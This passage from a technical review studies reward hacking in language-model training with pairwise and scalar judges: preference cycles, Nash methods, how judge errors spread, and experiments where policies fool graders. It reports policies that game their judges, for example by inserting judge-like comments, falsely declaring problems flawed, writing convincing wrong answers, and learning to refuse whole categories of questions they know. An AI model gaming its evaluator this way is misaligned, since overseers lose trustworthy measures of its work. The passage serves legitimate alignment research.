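| Always B | 9 | 0 |
| A 60%, C 40% | 6 | 0.4 |

The proxy favours the gamble, although it ranks every answer correctly and contains no cycle. Its spacing is wrong because the step from A to B is as large as the step from B to C. Scores based on wins minus losses always have this weakness, because they count how many rivals an answer beat, not by how much. For a single prompt, the only non-trivial proxy that avoids every such reversal is the target multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

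Hacking is easier to rule out when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. In general, for any reward on a finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial, non-equivalent reward that is unhackable with it, provided that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original statement lacked this condition. The correction does not affect the theorem about open sets.

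It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. A model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so the set of policies it can represent probably contains no open set in the theorem's sense. For infinite policy sets without an open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows unhackable pairs and one that does not. Their definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a high true reward but a low proxy reward, which training would be unlikely to find. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the gambling example, a policy that learned to write A reliably would give the best answer under both rewards.

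*Correlated Proxies* calls the definition too restrictive and offers another. Under this definition, a proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The judge in the four-answer example doesn't qualify as a proxy, at least on that one prompt. But an acyclic reward can qualify and still be exploited. Suppose a base policy writes short wrong answers 50% of the time, medium-length correct answers 49% of the time and very long wrong answers 1% of the time, and the proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3 respectively. If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its correlation with the proxy is 0.96. Yet a policy that maximises the proxy writes only the very long wrong answers, so its share of correct answers falls from 49% to zero.

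### Preferences that are truly cyclic

So far the answers have had a true order. For some requests they may not have one, and then a cycle is no mistake. Suppose three readers rank a brief, a detailed and a funny reply to the same message:

| Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Detailed | Funny |
| 2 | Detailed | Funny | Brief |
| 3 | Funny | Brief | Detailed |

Each reader's preferences are consistent, but the majority prefers brief answers to detailed ones, detailed to funny, and funny to brief, each by two votes to one. This is the Condorcet paradox, and the theorem of Liu, Long and colleagues implies that no scalar reward can capture these majority preferences. A single judge can produce the same cycle by comparing answers on three criteria and picking whichever wins on two of them.

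With all three verdicts in place, every reply has one win and one loss, so training doesn't push the policy in any direction. If a program deletes "funny beats brief", the scores become 1 for brief, 0 for detailed and −1 for funny, and the advantages become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training now moves the policy from funny to brief, although two in three readers prefer funny to brief. Asking more readers of the same kinds would not help, because every ranking contradicts at least one majority. If the program broke the loop at random each time, the pushes would cancel on average. If a fixed tie-breaking rule or a slight imbalance in the votes always broke it at the same place, the cleaning step would introduce a systematic error that recurs for the same kind of answer.

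*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows how slight the imbalance can be. In its example, one group of people prefers B to A, a second prefers A to C, a third prefers C to B, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the first group is 32% of the population and the others are 34% each, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A highest, and a policy that maximises that score produces only A. If the first group is 34% and the others are 33% each, the same procedure produces only B.

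How often majority preferences are really cyclic depends on how much people disagree. Liu, Long and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the possible ways of dividing a population among the six rankings of three answers produce a cycle. They also prove that if people draw their rankings at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows, even when some answers are more likely to rank high. Random rankings describe matters of taste better than arithmetic, where most informed people would agree. *Voting with the Graph*, which proposes removing cycles, acknowledges that answers may excel on different dimensions, such as accuracy and creativity, and that its method may then filter out valid preferences.

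### Methods that keep the cycles

An alternative is to give up on ranking the answers. In the approach of Munos and colleagues, a preference model takes two answers and estimates the probability $\mathcal{P}$ that a person would prefer one to the other. Training then looks for the policy with the best worst case against any rival policy:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

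This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to write the preferred answer, meaning that neither can gain by changing. For the three readers, the equilibrium policy writes each kind of reply a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any rival. For the population of 32%, 34% and 34%, it writes A and B 34% of the time each and C 32% of the time. Small changes in the population shift these shares only slightly.

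Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly could avoid reward hacking. It does avoid the errors that come from forcing a cycle into a ranking, but it cannot correct errors in the comparisons themselves. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, an answer that beats every other answer is the only equilibrium of the preference game. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, that equilibrium is the longest answer.

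In the four-answer example, the equilibrium of the judge's original verdicts gives the answers of 100, 300 and 400 words a probability of one third each. This is much better than always writing the longest answer, because the one correct verdict still affects the equilibrium. But if the answers are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from best to worst, the equilibrium averages 2.33 points, which is less than the 2.5 expected from choosing among the four at random.

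Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, give a general bound on the loss from using an imperfect preference model. They sample answers from a reference policy, compute the equilibrium under the model, and measure how far the result falls short of equilibrium under people's true preferences. With enough samples, the shortfall is at most $3\varepsilon C$, where $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error on pairs of reference answers and $C$ is one divided by the reference probability of the rarest answer. They also construct cases in which the shortfall is at least proportional to $\varepsilon C$, so a better algorithm would not remove the error. Rare answers are dangerous because they make $C$ large. If the reference policy writes some answer once in a hundred times, $C$ is at least 100, and a small average error no longer guarantees a small shortfall.

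Some methods that are based on a game in theory also reintroduce scores in practice. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) examines Direct Nash Optimization, whose practical version has an annotator score each answer and uses the scores in place of pairwise win rates. Scores cannot form a cycle, so this version loses the cyclic preferences that the game was meant to keep.

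## How training spreads the judge's consistent errors

One wrong ranking changes a policy very little, but a judge's systematic error does damage because training repeats it. After each small update, the policy generates the answers that the judge ranks in the next round.

### From a preference to a habit

Suppose a policy writes groups of eight answers, each either long or short and all equally correct. The judge always prefers a long answer to a short one and declares a tie between two of the same kind. If a group contains $k$ long answers, each of them beats the $8-k$ short ones and scores $8-k$, while each short answer scores $-k$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(8-k)}$, so the group-relative advantages are

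$$\hat{A}_{\text{long}} = \sqrt{\frac{8-k}{k}} \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{short}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{8-k}}$$

In a group of eight answers, a single long one gets an advantage of 2.65. With four of each kind, long answers get 1 and short ones get −1. When only one short answer is left, it gets −2.65. Long answers get the positive advantage in every mixed group, so they become more common until the groups contain nothing else. Growth is slow at first because few groups contain a long answer. If 1% of answers are long, only 8% of groups contain at least one, but if 10% are long, 57% do.

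Training can also push the policy's answers outside their initial range. Suppose they first range from 100 to 400 words, and the judge always picks the longer one. After some training they range from 300 to 600 words, and a 400-word answer, which used to win every comparison, now loses most of them. A judge that scored each answer separately and gave full marks to everything above 400 words would stop rewarding extra length at that point, but a judge that compares answers keeps rewarding it because the longer answer still wins.

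A weaker preference has the same effect. If the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time, a long answer still gains 0.2 points on average against each short one, and the policy that maximises this reward writes only long answers.

The effects of random errors largely cancel over many prompts, so the policy learns nothing from them, but they do weaken the training signal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calculates by how much for graders that accept or reject single answers. If $\rho^+$ is the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct answers rejected, random errors multiply the signal by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. A grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones therefore leaves 70% of the signal. For comparisons, flipping each verdict with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the average score by $1-2\varepsilon$.

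In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a text-to-image model with a pairwise judge, which raised its score on a test of how well images match their prompts from 61.3 to 69.5. When they flipped 10% of the judge's verdicts at random, the score still rose to 67.9, about four fifths of the original gain. Because the flips were random, the experiment gives no evidence about robustness to a biased judge.

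Some errors fall between the two kinds because they recur with a certain feature, but only some of the time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied rules that made a grader accept wrong answers containing a trigger. One rule, triggered by "python", made training collapse when it applied every time. When it applied 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the rule, probably because a correct answer then earned about twice as much reward on average as a wrong answer with the trigger. When a judge compares two equally good answers, there is no better answer to earn more reward, so even a weak preference can decide the direction of training.

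The same paper found that one systematic error can keep a model from exploiting another. A rule that rejected some correct answers because of their language pushed a Qwen model into writing Chinese. The model then rarely produced "Certainly", the English trigger for a second error, so it did not exploit that error.

### What the scores within a group conceal

Every comparison gives one point to the winner and takes one from the loser, so wins-minus-losses scores add up to zero. In HodgeRank notation, each pair contributes $Y_{ij}+Y_{ji}=0$. Deleting a verdict to break a cycle removes a plus one and a minus one, so the sum is still zero.

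The average reward is therefore zero throughout training, whether the answers improve or only grow longer. Win rates have the same limitation because their average is always one half. Gao and colleagues could see the proxy reward rise while the gold score fell, but a plot of Liu and colleagues' average reward after cycle removal would have been flat.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Tournament-GRPO* that when rewards come from knockout tournaments among a policy's answers, the reward curve is not a reliable sign of convergence, because the rivals change along with the policy. A knockout among eight answers always produces seven wins, however good the answers are. To make progress visible, developers can have the judge compare new answers with a fixed set from the reference policy. A rising win rate would show that the judge rates the new answers more highly, but developers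 would still need a separate measure of target quality to show that the answers are better.

The scores also don't reflect how much the answers differ. A strict ranking of four answers gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the top answer is the only correct one or differs from the bottom answer only by a comma. This matters more as the policy improves. At first, some answers to a prompt are wrong, and a decent judge ranks the answers mainly by correctness. Once the policy gets the prompt right every time, the judge's other preferences determine the whole ranking, and training reinforces them as strongly as it reinforced correctness before.

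Ties offer some protection against the judge's consistent errors, because a group in which every pair is tied has no effect on the policy. A prompt that pushes the judge to pick a clear winner, such as Liu and colleagues' P3, removes much of this protection.

Finally, removing the cycles within each group does not prevent cycles across groups. Suppose a judge prefers brief answers to detailed ones, detailed to funny, and funny to brief. The program may delete "funny beats brief" in one group and "brief beats detailed" in another. Each group then has a consistent ranking, but the remaining verdicts from the two groups together still contain all three preferences, and so form a cycle.

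A preference cycle can also unfold over time. While the policy writes mostly brief and detailed answers, training favours the brief ones. If a few funny answers then appear, they beat the brief ones and spread, until detailed answers return and beat them. No single group needs to contain all three kinds, so the program never finds a cycle, and the average reward stays at zero while the policy goes round in a circle. A judge with one fixed bias, such as length, instead moves the policy steadily in one direction, because its verdicts agree from group to group.

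Reversals between groups happen even more easily when the judge sees a whole group at once. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, showed a judge eight generated images in one message and asked for the best. They then replaced one image with a series of alternatives, each of which the judge considered worse than the other seven. Switching between different inferior images changed the winner among the other seven in 17.6 percentage points more groups than switching between near-identical versions of a single inferior image. So the judge may place A above B in one group and B above A in another, although each message yields a consistent ranking. Separate pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because the judge never sees a third image.

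### Which errors reach new questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested how far a policy that learns to exploit a judge on its training questions also does so on new ones. They ran 814 training runs with two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". They earned 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Each run used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, and the researchers then tested the policy on about 750 new ones. The graders included an answer key, five open-weight judges of about the policy's size, a much stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5), and artificial graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand.

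One of the artificial graders made errors with no pattern. It computed a hash of each question and wrong answer, a number that looks random but never changes for the same input, and accepted the answer if the number fell within a fixed 35% of the range. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35–36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted for individual training questions.

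These errors were perfectly repeatable, so averaging would not have reduced them. They still did not spread, because nothing visible in a new question or answer indicated which mistakes the grader would accept.

Errors about a recognisable kind of question spread easily. At their default settings the judges accepted many wrong answers, and policies trained with the Qwen3.5-9B judge learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At that setting the Qwen judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave the answer a 96% chance of being correct. The judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers Llama gave to training questions about the capitals of former states. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, none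 of which had appeared in training. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

To isolate the cause, the researchers built a grader that copied the Qwen judge's rejections at a much looser threshold, where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the twelve verdicts on former states. Llama refused 5% of the unseen questions about former states' capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected all twelve. Each figure is an average of three runs, and every run with the answers rejected had a higher refusal rate than every run with them accepted. Llama declined to answer 8% of ordinary test questions in one case and 6% in the other, so monitoring that rate would not have revealed the loss on former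 states.

The policy could also be more extreme than its judge. With the strict threshold, a judge based on OLMo-2 rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained with this judge refused 89% of the former-state questions but only 5% of the present-day ones. The reward partly explains this. "I don't know" earned half a point, so answering scored higher on average only if the judge accepted more than half the answers of that kind. A policy that maximised reward would therefore keep answering at a 46% rejection rate and stop at 84%. This rule does not predict the refusal rates well, however. With a looser threshold, a Mistral judge rejected 41% of the former-state answers and its policies refused 38% of the questions, where the rule predicts no refusals. Yue and Vance tested a rule of this type and found that it did not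 explain the differences between judges.

Preferences about the form of an answer spread too. One grader accepted all correct answers and also 80% of wrong answers with at least five words. In all eight runs the policy wrote longer answers to new questions. Yue and Vance compared different errors by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

| Grader's error | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
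|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by a hash | 1% |
| Rejects correct answers to a random half of each type of question | 4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepts wrong answers that every judge accepts | 26% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects correct answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

In the most extreme case, a smaller model trained without a KL penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. But changing the form of answers can also make them more accurate. Training with the OLMo judge led Llama to answer one set of questions in full sentences, and it then got right a third of the questions it had previously got wrong.

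Training spread the judge's knowledge much less than its preferences. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained one, which sampled 32 answers to every question and abstained where the samples agreed least. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the untrained policy, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it. A well-informed grader corrected only about one new answer in a hundred. Rewarding the policy for giving the majority answer among the untrained policy's samples worked almost as well as using the answer key, and the policy lost only 9–11% of the former-state capitals.

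Memorised wrong answers increased as the policy saw the same questions again, but the category-wide refusals were about as strong when it saw 3,840 questions once as when it saw 750 questions about five times. Using fresh prompts throughout training would therefore limit the memorised errors but not the refusals.

All of these judges scored single answers, so applying the results to pairwise rewards is an inference. The finding about form should carry over best, because the answers in a group differ in length and style, and a comparison can reward those differences. The finding about categories may not carry over. If a judge marks down every answer about former states equally, the error cancels out when those answers are compared. It would matter only if the group also contained an "I don't know" that the judge ranked above the real answers. Yue and Vance also looked for a similar effect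 in open-ended requests, but they trained no policy on that task because the judges' mistaken rejections were not concentrated in any category.

### Does comparing answers reduce reward hacking?

Several papers argue that comparisons are harder to exploit than scores. Wang and colleagues, who work with image generators, blame reward hacking on an "illusory advantage". Reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores. GRPO divides the differences by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, which is then tiny, so trivial differences turn into large advantages. Wang and colleagues conclude from this factor of $1/\sigma$ that the update grows as the scores move closer together. They instead compare the images in pairs and use win rates, which spread out between 0 and 1.

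The problem with this argument is that the win rates are standardised too. Scores of 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as the win rates for that ranking give. The differences are proportional to $\sigma$, so multiplying them by $1/\sigma$ produces advantages of the same overall size with either reward, even when the original differences are trivial.

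Win rates do limit the effect of outliers. If seven images score from 7.000 to 7.006 in steps of 0.001 and an eighth scores 7.030, the eighth image's advantage is 2.59 when computed from the scores but 1.53 when computed from the win rates. It still comes first, and if that is because the reward model gives dark images higher scores, training still moves towards dark images.

As a control, Wang and colleagues trained two policies using the same reward model, UnifiedReward, one on its scores and the other on win rates computed from those scores. In their sample images, the policy trained on scores drifted towards an unnaturally dark style, and the one trained on win rates did so much less. Slower training probably doesn't explain the difference, because the win-rate policy also ended with the higher UnifiedReward score (3.20 against 3.14). On the prompt-matching test, however, using win rates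 raised the score only from 63.6 to 64.3. Replacing UnifiedReward with a dedicated pairwise judge raised it to 69.5, so most of the total gain came with the change of judge.

The automatic measures of image quality were also poor at detecting the problem. A policy trained on HPSv2, another reward model, produced badly oversaturated images but beat the untrained model on all four measures, including three that no policy had trained on. The pairwise policy's higher scores on the same measures are therefore weak evidence that it avoided reward hacking, and the main evidence is the sample images.

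Yang and colleagues give a different reason for comparing answers. A policy soon learns to satisfy the easy or stylistic parts of a grading scheme, and after that most answers get similar high scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as judge, and scored the results on Deep Research Bench. Their tournaments split eight answers into small groups, let the winners advance, and repeated the process several times. The table shows overall scores at two points in training:

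| Reward | Step 600 | Step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.1 | – |
| One overall score per answer | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Separate criteria, each normalised (GDPO) | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament of pairs, three repeats | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Tournament of pairs, four repeats | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Training on a single overall score improved performance at first, but the entire gain later disappeared, which looks like over-optimisation. However, performance also fell under one of the tournament rewards, and GDPO, which uses no comparisons, matched the win rate by step 1,100. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these changes may be noise.

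The judge that supplied the rewards also graded the benchmark. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by having another model, Qwen3-30B, grade the policies from step 600. The tournaments in this check used groups of four answers with two winners each, not the pairs in the table. Every tournament policy beat every alternative, so the advantage did not depend entirely on pleasing the training judge. But the second evaluator belongs to the same model family as the first and may share some of its preferences. The check also excluded later policies, where exploitation would have had more time to develop. Yang and colleagues write that comparison "does not eliminate judge-side errors".

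The image study by Chang and colleagues isolates the effect of comparison better, because it keeps one judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and changes only how the researchers question it. Their method, Swap-Pair, shows each pair in both orders and adds up the judge's log odds for each image. The image with the higher total wins, and its reward is its number of wins, with half a point for a tie. The resulting verdicts can form cycles, and the reward leaves them in. (A separate rule removes some candidates when the task is to pick a single best image, but training does not use it.)

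Asking the judge about each pair in only one order introduced a large error. The image shown first won 62.5% of comparisons, and the program always showed the earlier-generated image first, so the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last. The judge makes this error consistently, but the policy cannot exploit it because an image's content cannot affect its place in the generation order. The error therefore acts like noise in training. Improvements from asking in both orders are thus evidence that a cleaner signal helps, but they do not establish whether comparisons prevent exploitation.

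After 200 steps, a separate preference model, HPSv2.1, preferred the Swap-Pair policy's image to the original model's on 66.4% of prompts. The figure was 62.6% for the policy trained on comparisons in one order, 56.2% for the one trained on ratings of individual images, and 55.0% for the one trained by showing the judge the whole group at once. All four figures are averages over 16 runs per method. Human raters chose the Swap-Pair images over the whole-group method's in 58.6% of judgements, and over the one-order method's in 54.6%. They did not compare Swap-Pair with the policy trained on the same judge's individual ratings, which would have been the most direct human test of comparisons against scores.

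Chang and colleagues report no sign of reward hacking after 600 steps. Colour saturation stayed within 1.4% of the original model's, and image diversity remained at 94% of the original level. The main runs used a KL weight of 0.4, ten times that of a published configuration, which would have slowed any drift. Swap-Pair kept its lead over three other rewards in 1,000-step runs with the lower weight, but it could have done so even if the policies exploited all four rewards to some extent. Measuring saturation and diversity detects failures that researchers already knew to look for, and a policy could drift towards another feature that the judge scores highly without changing either.

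## Over-optimisation measured under rewards without cycles

To tell whether a policy is exploiting its reward, researchers need a measure of target quality that is not used in training. Most experiments with such a measure use a single score to reward each answer, so any exploitation in them happened under a reward without preference cycles.

### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judgement, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

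The answer with the higher gold score always won, so the data, unusually, contained neither random errors nor cycles. The policy still over-optimised, even though cycle removal could at best produce data like these.

The researchers optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training, the policy writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

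$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it wears off. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola with its peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta$ to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$. With illustrative coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the reinforcement learning curve looks like this:

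| KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

Whatever the coefficients, the formula predicts that the gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The peak's position is very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to one of 106 and raises the gain there to 3.09. In the fitted curves for reinforcement learning, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every size. With larger reward models, over-optimisation therefore began at a higher KL divergence and the peak gain was higher.

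The proxy score, by contrast, kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to $d$, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it accurately predicted the scores at $n = 60{,}000$. The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the test raised the maximum divergence from 5.9 to 10.0.

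They also calculated the effect of random error alone. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the expected gold score, but by less than the proxy score rises. If the noise and the gold scores have equal variance, each extra proxy point adds half a gold point on average. Such noise can't explain the fall in gold score, which the researchers attribute mainly to systematic failures on answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

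The gold model also made mistakes. One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The top answer among a hundred, about a tornado, had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer among 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The curves therefore measure departure from the gold model's scores, and the policies may also have exploited errors that the gold model shared with the proxies.

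### Later confirmations

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It measured quality by win rates, as judged by GPT-4. The formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

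The pattern also appears when a language model supplies the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with judges that did not reason before scoring earned ever higher rewards from those judges, but their scores from a stronger gold judge eventually fell.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) replaced the gold judge with correct answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge evaluated each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. On held-out problems, the policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's 67%, peaked at 72.6%, and then fell while its reward kept rising. A policy trained on the correct answers peaked at 77.3%.

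Averaging eight votes removes much of the random error, so the policy probably exploited mostly systematic error. Its solutions also suggest this. The policy learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. It also declared problems flawed and wrote in an authoritative tone.

### Acceptance without accuracy

In other experiments the policy never improved. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (a single-author paper, separate from those cited as Wang and colleagues), trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. Eight judges supplied the rewards, in 12 policy–judge pairs. Each judge received the problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was based on how much more likely the judge was to call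 the final answer correct than incorrect. Training used GRPO with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty.

With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers to 200 held-out problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91 in 150 steps, while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy never exceeded its starting value by more than 0.04, about one standard error, in any pair.

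To compare the judges, Wang set each one's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers, and then followed its false-positive rate. The depth of exploitation is the rise in this rate as a share of the largest rise possible. For the pair above, the rate went from 0.27 to 0.86, which is about 0.8 of the way to 1. The table compares depth with the judge's AUC at the start, which is the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. (An AUC of 0.5 is guessing.)

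| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Acceptance | Accuracy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.85 |
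| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.80 |

Judges with higher AUC tended to be exploited less deeply. Across all 12 pairs, the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The interval is too narrow because it treats the pairs as independent, although they share judges and policies. AUC also predicts depth only loosely, since the three judges with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.84 ended at depths from 0.67 to 0.85.

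The judge's quality may matter more than its lead over the policy. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than the 7B judge had over the larger one, yet it reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairs were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about the case Kenton and colleagues studied.

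As a control, Wang repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so its flat accuracy under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by 0.022, with an interval that includes zero. It might not have improved in 150 steps under any reward, although that does not explain why its accuracy fell under most of the judges.

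The accuracy figures above come from greedy decoding, in which the policy always writes its most probable next token. During training, the policy instead samples its answers at random, and the accuracy of these samples rose early in 11 of the 12 pairs before falling. Wang checked four of the 11 and found that the policy was mostly producing its greedy answers more often. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy had risen by 0.23, while its greedy accuracy had risen by only 0.035, an increase within the margin of error. Measuring only sampled accuracy would have shown a classic rise and fall. The rise is a real improvement for a user who receives sampled answers, but the policy had not learned to solve many new problems.

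The wrong solutions that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the policy gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge scored this answer 0.82. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, the first error was a wrong approach in 127 and an arithmetic mistake in 54. For every judge in the table, the wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than those it rejected, so a check for growing length would not have detected the problem.

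The study is limited to one task, one judging prompt and small models, and each judge gave its verdict in a single token without reasoning. Each pair had two to four training runs, and the control had two per policy. The program that extracted final answers also made mistakes. In a sample of 300 accepted answers that it had marked wrong, 17 were right. Stronger judges that reason, or a KL penalty, might have produced a different pattern.

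### A model that judges itself

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same divergence when a model supplied its own reward. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each GSM8K training question, judged them without seeing the correct answer, and learned from pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. A program checked the model's final answers on the test set against the correct ones.

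After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. Acceptance rose because the wrong answers had become more convincing, not because the judge had become more lenient. When Zhou froze the original judge and gave it only wrong answers, on a smaller set of questions, its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89. In a control that rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 0.01.

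Zhou also derived an upper bound on this gap. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

$$\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was about 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.51. The bound follows from arithmetic, since a judge cannot accept more than all the answers. The interesting result is how close training came to it:

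| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The results in the first two rows depend on Zhou deliberately limiting the policy to little more than a final answer, which kept its accuracy low. With normal reasoning, the policy made few errors on these problems, so the judge had few wrong answers to accept. The dangerous tasks are those that a policy still often gets wrong, which are also the tasks developers have most reason to train on.

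The table's figures for the largest possible gap are based on accuracy before training, so they hold only if accuracy does not fall. In Wang's experiment with the OLMo-2-1B judge, this method would have given a maximum of 0.67, but the gap reached 0.98 because accuracy fell to 0.02.

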